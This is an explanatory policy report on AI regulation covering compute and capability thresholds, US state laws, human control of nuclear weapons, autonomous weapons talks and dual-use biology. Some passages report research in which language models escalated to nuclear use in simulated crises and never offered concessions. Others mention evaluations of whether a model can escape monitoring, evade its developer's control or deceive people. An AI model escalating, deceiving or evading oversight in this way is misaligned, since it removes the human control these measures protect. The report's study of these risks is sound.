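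Rules on uses are most effective when the user is known and has something to lose. An inspector can visit a hospital, and a court can fine an employer. These rules do less to stop someone planning an attack, because that person won't register it as a high-risk application and the attack is already a crime. Suing the developer afterwards may not work either. Wang and colleagues note that the law is generally reluctant to hold makers of general-purpose tools liable for harms they couldn't foresee, and telephone makers aren't liable for crimes that people organise by phone.

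### Rules on capabilities

Developers already set capability thresholds for themselves. The following outline of the procedure is based on a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

1. The developer describes a route to disaster, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and breaks it into steps.
2. Before testing, the developer names an ability that would make the risk intolerable without safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy such a weapon.
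3. Testers ask novices to carry out a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without it, and compare how often each group succeeds.
4. The developer uses the result to decide whether to continue, add safeguards or hold the model back.

Even a well-run trial may not show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Suppose the threshold is a rise of 10 percentage points in the success rate. Five out of 100 novices succeed without the model, and 20 out of another 100 succeed with it. The measured rise is 15 points, but with groups of this size the true rise could plausibly be from 6 to 24 points, which includes values below the threshold. With 20 people in each group and the same success rates, the trial could not rule out that the model made no difference. A law based on such trials would need a rule for whether to restrict a model when the result is uncertain.

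A line based on capability would also have to name particular tasks, because there is no general scale of ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares AI benchmarks with a thermometer. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same anywhere on the scale, but nobody can say that ten more points on a benchmark always mean the same improvement. A ban on models above a certain "intelligence score" would therefore rely on a number whose relation to danger nobody knows.

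Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, rejects capability thresholds as the main safeguard. *Taking control*, Miotti's paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, argues that testers would need a complete list of dangerous abilities and a reliable test for each, and neither exists. People often discover what a model can do long after millions have started using it. Miotti would make developers prove that a model is safe, as companies must in the nuclear industry. They might have to show, for instance, that it can't deceive people on its own initiative, or that getting round its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. But the paper concedes that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". Until they learn how, requiring developers to prove safety would in effect ban every model the rule covered.

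Test results also apply only to the model as it was on the day of the test. Other companies adapt, or fine-tune, models after release, and Wang and colleagues warn that the effects are often unpredictable. They criticise SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed, because it would have made developers assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm. They argue that the harm depends on how people deploy the model, which no test of the model alone can capture. This objection is strong for hiring or lending but weaker for catastrophic misuse, where testers can assume a hostile and determined user and assess how much the model would help that user.

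### When a rule may target the technology

Wang and colleagues treat capability and compute thresholds alike as technical proxies for harm. They accept such rules only as a last resort, when three conditions hold:

1. Rules that ignore the technology and target the harm are demonstrably impractical.
2. The risk is severe and plausible, and it stems from the technology itself.
3. The benefits of the rule outweigh the damage it does.

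Nuclear power meets the first condition. Because contamination lasts so long that penalties after an accident would be inadequate, regulators control the materials and the reactors. Help with engineering a pandemic is a strong candidate for similar treatment, although under the third condition regulators would have to weigh the loss to biological research. The conditions can also justify rules against harms that are far from catastrophic. For example, image generators could be required to block fake sexual images of real people, which anyone can otherwise make cheaply and in large numbers.

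Preventing the use of AI in nuclear command may not require limits on the technology's capability or computing power. Few governments have nuclear weapons, and each can forbid its own forces to connect AI to a launch system. A ban on this use is therefore practical, and it would cover simple programs as well as advanced ones.

Even a justified rule can push developers towards something no safer. Wang and colleagues describe how European law on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers responded by using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, which gave them commercially attractive crops that the rule didn't cover. These crops may be at least as risky as those it did cover. An AI developer could similarly keep a model just below a compute threshold and improve it by other means.

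### Rules on computing power

Compute thresholds appeal to regulators because developers can calculate how much computation training will take before they start, and officials don't have to judge what the model will be used for or how capable it will be. For a language model, a common estimate is six times the number of adjustable parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

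That example falls just above the threshold in the EU's AI Act. If a developer uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a general-purpose model, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may contest the presumption. The Commission may also designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and it can change the threshold.

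California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The count includes fine-tuning, and the law is aimed mainly at developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Both laws use computing power to decide which developers have extra duties, and a developer that meets them may build a model of any size.

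Miotti proposed to use it for a ban. The plan has two thresholds:

- Below a "danger threshold", for which the paper gives no number, developers could carry on as before.
- Between the danger threshold and a "moratorium threshold", they would need to convince a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low.
- Above the moratorium threshold, initially 10<sup>24</sup> operations, nobody could develop AI except a single international consortium.

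The consortium would also revise the thresholds as methods improved. Miotti supported the figure of 10<sup>24</sup> with an old forecast of when computers would match the brain, the exam results of GPT-4, and experts' predictions that human-level AI was near. These are reasons to worry about large models in general, but they don't show that danger begins at 10<sup>24</sup> rather than at ten times more or less. Aguirre, who like Miotti wants to prevent superintelligence, proposed a cap of 10<sup>27</sup>, a thousand times higher.

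Any single computing threshold will also cover some harmless models and miss some harmful ones. Wang and colleagues give the examples of a climate model, which may need enormous amounts of computing, and a bot that spreads misinformation, which needs little. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects to a proposed American threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs because it could burden smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). His objection is strongest if crossing the threshold brings expensive duties, since only having to fill in a form would burden a small developer slightly.

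### How a compute threshold wears away

A fixed computing threshold becomes less meaningful as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model of a given ability would need about a sixth as many operations each year as the year before.

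| Time | Ability that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations today | Ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| After three years | 4.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

At this rate the requirement falls tenfold about every 15 months. The estimate is uncertain, but even if efficiency only tripled each year, an ability that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations to reach today would take 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two years. The European Commission could keep up by dividing its threshold by six every year, but it would then have to supervise more and more developers, many of them small.

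California's threshold already seems to miss some highly capable models, judging by figures that Anthropic released on 4 December 2026. The company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure came from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. A model below 10<sup>26</sup> is not a "frontier model" under SB 53, so releasing it doesn't trigger the duties attached to releasing a frontier model, however capable it is. The law can still apply to the company if it has trained a model above the threshold.

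A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that "most" allows for the strongest Claude models to have used more. The commenter had guessed 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for one family of Claude models and now had to lower the estimate. Outsiders evidently can't work out a model's training compute from its performance, so inspectors would need the developer's records or their own way to monitor data centres. The user who started the discussion called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. If strong models need less computing power, a secret project could be small enough to hide.

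Some researchers are looking for a better measure than a count of operations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss reflects some efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. But Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. A limit on loss alone would encourage developers to rely more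 on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns could bring safety risks.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes regulating how a company divides its computing power instead of how much goes into one model. Companies would disclose what share they use to make AI more capable, and independent auditors would check. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway period of AI improving AI, by a year. Regulators would not have to choose a limit on operations per model, but the cap would slow harmless advances as well as dangerous ones.

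### More than 50 deaths or a billion dollars

SB 53 sets a compute threshold and also defines the harms that developers must plan for. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition of those harms. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

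Under both laws, a "catastrophic risk" must be foreseeable and material, and it must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause over $1 billion in damage, as set out in Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
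- engages in certain kinds of criminal conduct without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

An earlier version of the RAISE Act had spoken of "critical harm" and set the number at 100 deaths.

These risks trigger duties to disclose and plan. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and in their transparency reports they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They must also report serious incidents, which in California generally means within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's death is imminent. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes California's SB 53 as a way to generate evidence. Policymakers risk entrenching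 bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they wait, so the law makes companies disclose what they know and lets officials check it.

The legal threshold is far below extinction. Fifty people are one in 160 million of the world's population, and the world economy produces a billion dollars in goods and services roughly every five minutes. A single airliner crash could kill more than fifty people. Under this report's definitions, many incidents that these laws call catastrophic would be serious accidents that a country could recover from.

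A low threshold is sensible for a duty to plan and report, because the duty is a light burden and the information may reveal a larger danger. A model that can help someone kill 51 people with a pathogen might also help them kill millions, since the early steps are much the same. Blocking a model is a heavier measure, but TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill from Anthropic that would use the same numbers to decide which models to block. If Congress adopted such a rule, the dispute would shift to how likely the harm has to be, since many useful technologies, including cars and medicines, carry a very small chance of causing 50 deaths.

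### Combining the three methods

A threshold needs to be more accurate when the consequences of crossing it are harsher. A computing-power threshold is accurate enough for determining who must run tests, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses it loses only some time and money. It is too crude to be the only basis for banning a model, unless building larger models is itself the danger, as Miotti and Aguirre believe.

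A regulator could therefore use computing power as a first filter. Developers planning a training run above the threshold would notify the regulator before starting. Since the threshold becomes less effective over time, the law should require the regulator to review it at least once a year and add a second trigger for smaller models that do unusually well on common tests.

Capability tests would then determine what happens to the models the filter catches. Anthropic's proposal, as Radar Digital describes it, would measure what the finished model can do, whether it can escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building its successors. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal processes. If a model crossed a capability threshold, the developer could withhold it or release it with safeguards that the evaluators had tried to break. A moratorium on further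 training would make sense only if the tests showed a danger that no available safeguard could contain.

Rules on uses would apply to models of any size. The hiring program would face audits even if it ran on a laptop, and the ban on AI in nuclear launch would cover every program. The charity could keep drafting its letters with a model that had passed the tests.

This combination still has a gap. Suppose a small group takes a model that anyone can download and fine-tunes it to design pathogens, using 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The group is far below any compute threshold, won't submit the result for testing, and is already willing to break the law. Wang and colleagues suggest looking at every step between a harmful intention and the harm. To carry out an attack, the group would still need biological materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Suppliers can screen their customers, and governments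 can license work with the most dangerous agents. Those controls work even when nobody knows the model exists, unless AI shows the group how to make a weapon from materials that nobody screens.

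## Which military uses have states agreed to ban, and where does agreement stop?

The state itself is often the user of military AI, so no outside regulator can refuse it a licence. Governments have to bind themselves, through their own laws or agreements with rivals. The laws of war already forbid soldiers to attack civilians deliberately with any weapon or software, but no treaty specifically bans a military use of AI. States come closest to agreement on keeping humans in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They disagree about weapons that choose their own targets, and they have barely begun to discuss limits on software that helps people choose targets.

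### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. France and the United Kingdom have made similar statements, according to Breaking Defense (2025). None of these statements set up inspections or defined what control requires.

A month later, Biden signed the US defence authorisation act for 2025. Section 1638 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include how the weapons function, the checks that an order is genuine, and the "positive human actions" needed to carry out a president's decision. The policy is broader than the Biden-Xi statement because it also covers what happens after the decision. But it sets no penalty, and the armed forces themselves must judge whether a given system compromises a safeguard.

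Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) contains more detailed proposals by an American and a Chinese scholar. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would allow only humans to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would ban AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Jiang also wants a military hotline for AI incidents, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious network activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. This could cause a nuclear crisis even if neither country had given AI any authority over its missiles.

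The latest appeal came on 4 December 2026 from the 75 states that have ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. They called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned about AI in command, communication and early warning systems, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine states known or believed to have nuclear weapons boycotted the conference. The treaty binds only its members, which have already renounced nuclear weapons.

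| Text | Who is behind it | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | The US and Chinese presidents | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Declaration |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | US Congress | Nuclear safeguards, including human action to carry out the president's decision | Policy in domestic law, without penalties |
| Brookings proposals, September 2026 | One American and one Chinese scholar | Nuclear decisions, and cyberattacks on nuclear command | None |
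| Conference declaration, 4 December 2026 | 75 states without nuclear weapons | Human control, with a warning about command and early warning systems | Declaration that the nuclear-armed states had no part in |

Even the Soviet Union, which had a strong motive for automatic retaliation, kept people in the launch process. In the 1980s it built Perimeter, a system that could send launch orders to missiles if a first strike had killed the country's leaders. David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that the Soviets considered a fully automatic version but left the final step to a few duty officers in a bunker.

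A binding ban would therefore require nuclear-armed states to give up little. They have held back because they distrust limits on AI in general. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) notes that President Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, while Beijing sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve US dominance. Nuclear arms control has also weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. But Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that states may find it easier to agree on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons than on either separately.

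At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Before the summit, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had urged Trump to reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons and let experts on both sides work out the details, arguing that this fit his own call for arms control (CNAS, 2026).

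Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that Chinese participants in unofficial talks have begun to explain what they mean by "meaningful human control", but their American counterparts do not use the term. Jiang wants a shared definition so that the two governments can't use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. Without one, an officer who has ten minutes to examine the evidence and an officer who has ten seconds to press a button could both count as a human in control.

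### From sensor to launch

A nuclear launch is the end of a chain of steps, and AI could enter at any of them.

| Step | What AI could do | How it could fail | Would a ban on machine launch authority apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Classify signals from satellites and radar | It takes a reflection or a test for an attack | No |
| Analysis | Combine reports and estimate what a rival intends | It takes an exercise for preparation for war | No |
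| Options | Draw up and rank possible responses | It leaves out waiting or negotiating | No |
| Authorisation | Decide whether to launch | It orders a launch that no leader wanted | Yes |
| Release | Check and pass on the order, then fire | It accepts a false order or fires without one | Only if the wording extends this far |

AI is already used in the early part of the chain. In March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association in Washington. Kimball also cited a US commission on AI, which in 2021 described how data usually passed from a sensor through a series of people to a weapon, and expected AI to automate some of the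 stages in between. Automating those stages would leave fewer people who might notice a mistake.

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The system gave the warning a high reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, because a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

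Petrov's job was to judge the warning and report it, and he had no authority to launch. If an AI system had done that job and passed the alarm on as genuine, Soviet leaders would still have decided whether to launch, as a ban on machine launch authority requires. But they would have had to decide within a few minutes, with a report that five missiles were coming.

A very accurate warning system can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, that the system always detects a real one, and that on a quiet day it raises a false alarm one time in 10,000. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then

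0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 1 per cent

The system is right on 99.99 per cent of days, but about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. An officer who heard only the first figure would tend to believe an alarm. In a crisis, an attack is more likely, so an alarm is more credible, but a false alarm is also more dangerous.

Human control therefore helps only if people question the system's output. Suppose one officer examines the evidence independently and rejects nine false alarms in ten, while another trusts the system and rejects one in ten. Nine times as many false alarms reach the country's leaders when the second officer is on duty. Psychologists call the second officer's deference automation bias. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball warns that leaders under stress are prone to it, and that AI systems often sound confident when they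 are wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found evidence of automation bias in a simple military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and let them change their answers after receiving advice. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and those who knew most were better balanced. The participants were ordinary adults with nothing at stake, so the results can't show how a trained officer would behave, but they suggest that a short introductory course on AI could make an officer's judgement worse.

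Banning AI from early warning altogether would give up a real benefit, since a good system might have recognised the sunlight that set off Petrov's false alarm. It would be better to regulate these earlier steps under strict conditions. A military could require a second kind of sensor, with separate software, to confirm every alarm. It could show officers how often past alarms were false, and test them with planted errors. Any list of options would have to include waiting. Kimball proposes automated "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation, and also proposes that nuclear-armed states give up plans for prompt retaliation. Giving up those plans may do more than any rule about software, because a leader who doesn't have to decide within minutes can look for evidence that the machine missed.

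### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested how language models behave when they make the decisions. Eight copies of a model each ran a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Every day each copy chose from 27 actions, ranging from sending a message to launching a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers ran the simulation with five models in three settings: a quiet start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

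All five models escalated in ways that were difficult to predict, and some built up arms even in the quiet setting. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without safety training, whose reasoning about nuclear weapons in one run included "We have it! Let's use it." All five models are now several generations old, so their exact scores are mainly of historical interest.

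Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used much stronger models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash). Two models at a time played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the game could make an action more severe than the model had chosen.

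In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons, but all-out nuclear war was rare. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, but never chose any. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, so testing it only without deadlines would have made it look safer than it was.

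The figure of 20 out of 21 can't be used to predict how often these models would use nuclear weapons in real crises. With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 76 per cent to nearly 100, even for repeats of the same games. The games were also fictional, and the models may have treated them as contests to win. Human players didn't face the same choices, so the result doesn't show whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been.

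*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with teams simulated by older language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The simulated teams often agreed with the human ones, but they could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario significantly affected their choices.

All of these experiments had a model act as the leader, the one role that states already agree it shouldn't have. Payne's result matters more immediately for the stage when staff prepare options. If staff officers asked a similar model for possible responses and it never suggested a concession, the president would be choosing freely from an incomplete list. To test this directly, researchers would have to give some officers AI advice and others none, and compare their decisions.

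### The Red Cross proposal for autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to uphold the laws of war, wants a two-tier treaty on autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. A person switches the weapon on, but the weapon itself triggers the strike when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile" (ICRC, 2022). The definition covers simple machines as well as those that use AI. Some warships, for example, already carry defences that automatically detect and shoot down incoming missiles.

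The treaty would ban two types of autonomous weapon. One is the unpredictable weapon, whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The other is the anti-personnel weapon, which targets human beings directly. For all other autonomous weapons, the position paper ICRC (2026) proposes these limits:

- restrictions on the types of target
- restrictions on how long, how widely and on what scale the weapon operates
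- use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present
- human supervision, with the ability to step in and switch the weapon off in time

Laurent Gisel of the ICRC stressed that the organisation does not want to ban every autonomous weapon, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. A warship's missile defence, for example, would remain legal because it attacks clearly defined military objects in a controlled setting.

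The reason for the ban on anti-personnel weapons is that sensors can't reliably judge whether the laws of war protect a person. Those laws protect soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and a person's status can change within seconds. A weapon that fires at anyone who matches the profile of an enemy fighter may kill people who have stopped fighting. In a paper for the talks held in August, ICRC (2026) adds that police forces might also adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

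The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects is not always clear, because an autonomous weapon that attacks tanks also kills the people inside them. The ICRC could reply that a tank is a military object whoever is driving it, but this argument is weaker for pickup trucks, which both fighters and farmers use. The rule against using the permitted weapons near civilians is therefore especially important.

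Predictability is also a matter of degree, and an enemy will try to create conditions that no test covered. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Rajan and Badman (2025) list poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the main risks of AI-powered weapons, along with unexpected escalation and weaker human oversight. They regard these as threats to military effectiveness too, so commanders have their own reasons to want unpredictable weapons banned.

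Unlike the two-tier scheme for AI as a whole, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would ban weapons that are likely to break the laws of war, even if no single one could kill more than a few people. Large numbers of them could still be catastrophic. The ICRC notes that autonomous weapons can be fairly cheap and easy to build, so armies probably won't be the only ones to have them.

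### The weapons talks of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counted 98 states that supported or were open to such a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

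The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The draft text states had been discussing already had a two-tier structure, an approach ICRC (2026) calls "widely supported", so the main dispute was over the form of the rules and how soon to adopt them.

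The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia argued that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that the talks must also take states' defence interests into account. Both want fewer limits on developing such weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Supporters of a treaty reply that existing law was not written for machines that make targeting decisions. Al-Monitor reported in March that Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, pointed to the view that the law leaves a gap in accountability because it puts obligations on states and individuals but not on machines.

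The leading military powers have held back from non-binding commitments as well as binding ones. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, the United States and China both declined to join a non-binding declaration on the responsible military use of AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

In 1995, members of the same convention adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China all later joined the protocol. Armies gave up little because it still let them use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban because armies expect much more from them. States at war badly want drones that can find their own targets, because these still work when the enemy jams their radio links.

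States that want a treaty could negotiate one among themselves outside the convention, as others did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would avoid the veto, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either of those treaties. A treaty on autonomous weapons without them could still restrict its members and make such weapons less respectable, though it would not bind the states most able to build them.

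Waiting could also make a ban harder to accept. Activists say that armies in a few conflicts have already used drones that can strike independently, although not on a large scale. By 2028 more armies may have bought these drones and built their plans around them.

### The strike on the Minab school

The treaty under discussion would not cover every use of AI to help kill people. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The US military struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with help from Maven, a system from the American company Palantir that uses AI to help find and select them. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The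 Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one.

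If a person approved the strike, Maven was not acting as an autonomous weapon in the Red Cross's sense, and the proposed bans would not apply. But the pace raises doubts about how carefully that person could have reviewed the target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If ten teams had shared the work equally, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. Planners may have checked many of the targets long before the war began, which would have allowed more time for review, but a building's use could have changed since then.

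The argument for banning AI targeting support is that it lets a military select targets faster than people can check them. Suppose 99 per cent of a system's suggestions are correct. It makes one mistake every ten days if it suggests ten targets a day, but ten mistakes a day if it suggests a thousand, and officers then have less time to check each target. Human approval becomes a formality, and targeting support differs little in practice from an autonomous weapon.

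A complete ban might still not have saved the school. If the intelligence was out of date, officers working without AI could have made the same mistake, as armies often have. Targeting software can also protect civilians, for example by checking a proposed target against recent images and a list of schools and hospitals. A single failure, however terrible, does not threaten humanity's survival, so a scheme that sorts uses by the scale of disaster they could cause would put targeting support in the regulated group.

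The conditions would have to be strict. Before each strike, someone would need to confirm that the intelligence was recent. Reviewers would need a minimum time to assess each target and the power to reject it. The military would also have to keep records of what the software suggested and what each person decided. If reviewers in practice almost never had time to reject a suggestion, the law could treat the system as an autonomous weapon and apply the stricter rules. Europe's AI Act could not impose any of these conditions because it exempts military systems.

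Regulating in stages also requires that somebody outside the chain of command learns what went wrong. Nine months after the strike, the public still could not tell whether the software, the database or the officers had failed, so legislators had no sound basis for tightening the rules or leaving them alone. Legislators could set a deadline for publishing a proper account of any fatal error, and require a military that misses it to suspend the system until it publishes one. Governments at war will resist that. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, has cited AI-directed strikes in the Iran war as evidence that AI now plays a key role on the battlefield, and a military that agrees will be reluctant to switch its system off.

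## What can be banned when harmful and beneficial work need the same skills?

A ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons prevents little beneficial work, because that authority has no peaceful use. Many other dangerous abilities do have peaceful uses. A virologist designing a vaccine must know how a virus infects people and escapes their immune systems, and someone trying to make the virus deadlier would need the same knowledge. A programmer repairing a flaw in a hospital's software must understand what an intruder could do with it. Specialists describe knowledge and tools that have both harmful and beneficial uses as "dual-use."

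The problem is older than AI. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, cite the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 as a demonstration that gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, can serve both harmful and beneficial purposes. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes synthetic DNA as fundamental to American biotechnology.

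A total ban on using AI in virology or computer security would mainly hinder defenders, such as vaccine researchers and hospital programmers, because they would obey it. Terrorists and criminal gangs already break the law. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's contribution to biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as the threat it poses.

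Developers can't easily give a model the useful skills without the dangerous ones either. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, thinks skill at cyberattacks increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Banning every model that could attack a network might therefore also ban every model that programs well.

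### What biology already forbids

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bases its ban on purpose. It forbids states to develop, produce or keep biological agents of types and in quantities not justified by a peaceful purpose, such as protecting people from disease. The ban applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it already covers biological weapons designed with AI.

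A ban on purposes is hard to check because the same equipment can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme, partly behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, as Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand*.

Governments can also forbid some research. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that under a US policy of July 2026 there are "categories of research too risky to pursue" (quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). His examples include dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. A ban like this works best when it names a narrow kind of experiment that few researchers need.

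Access rules govern most of the remaining dangerous work. They leave the work legal but limit who may do it and on what terms. For example, only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may hold live smallpox virus. For AI, such rules can apply to the model, the user, the data or the physical materials.

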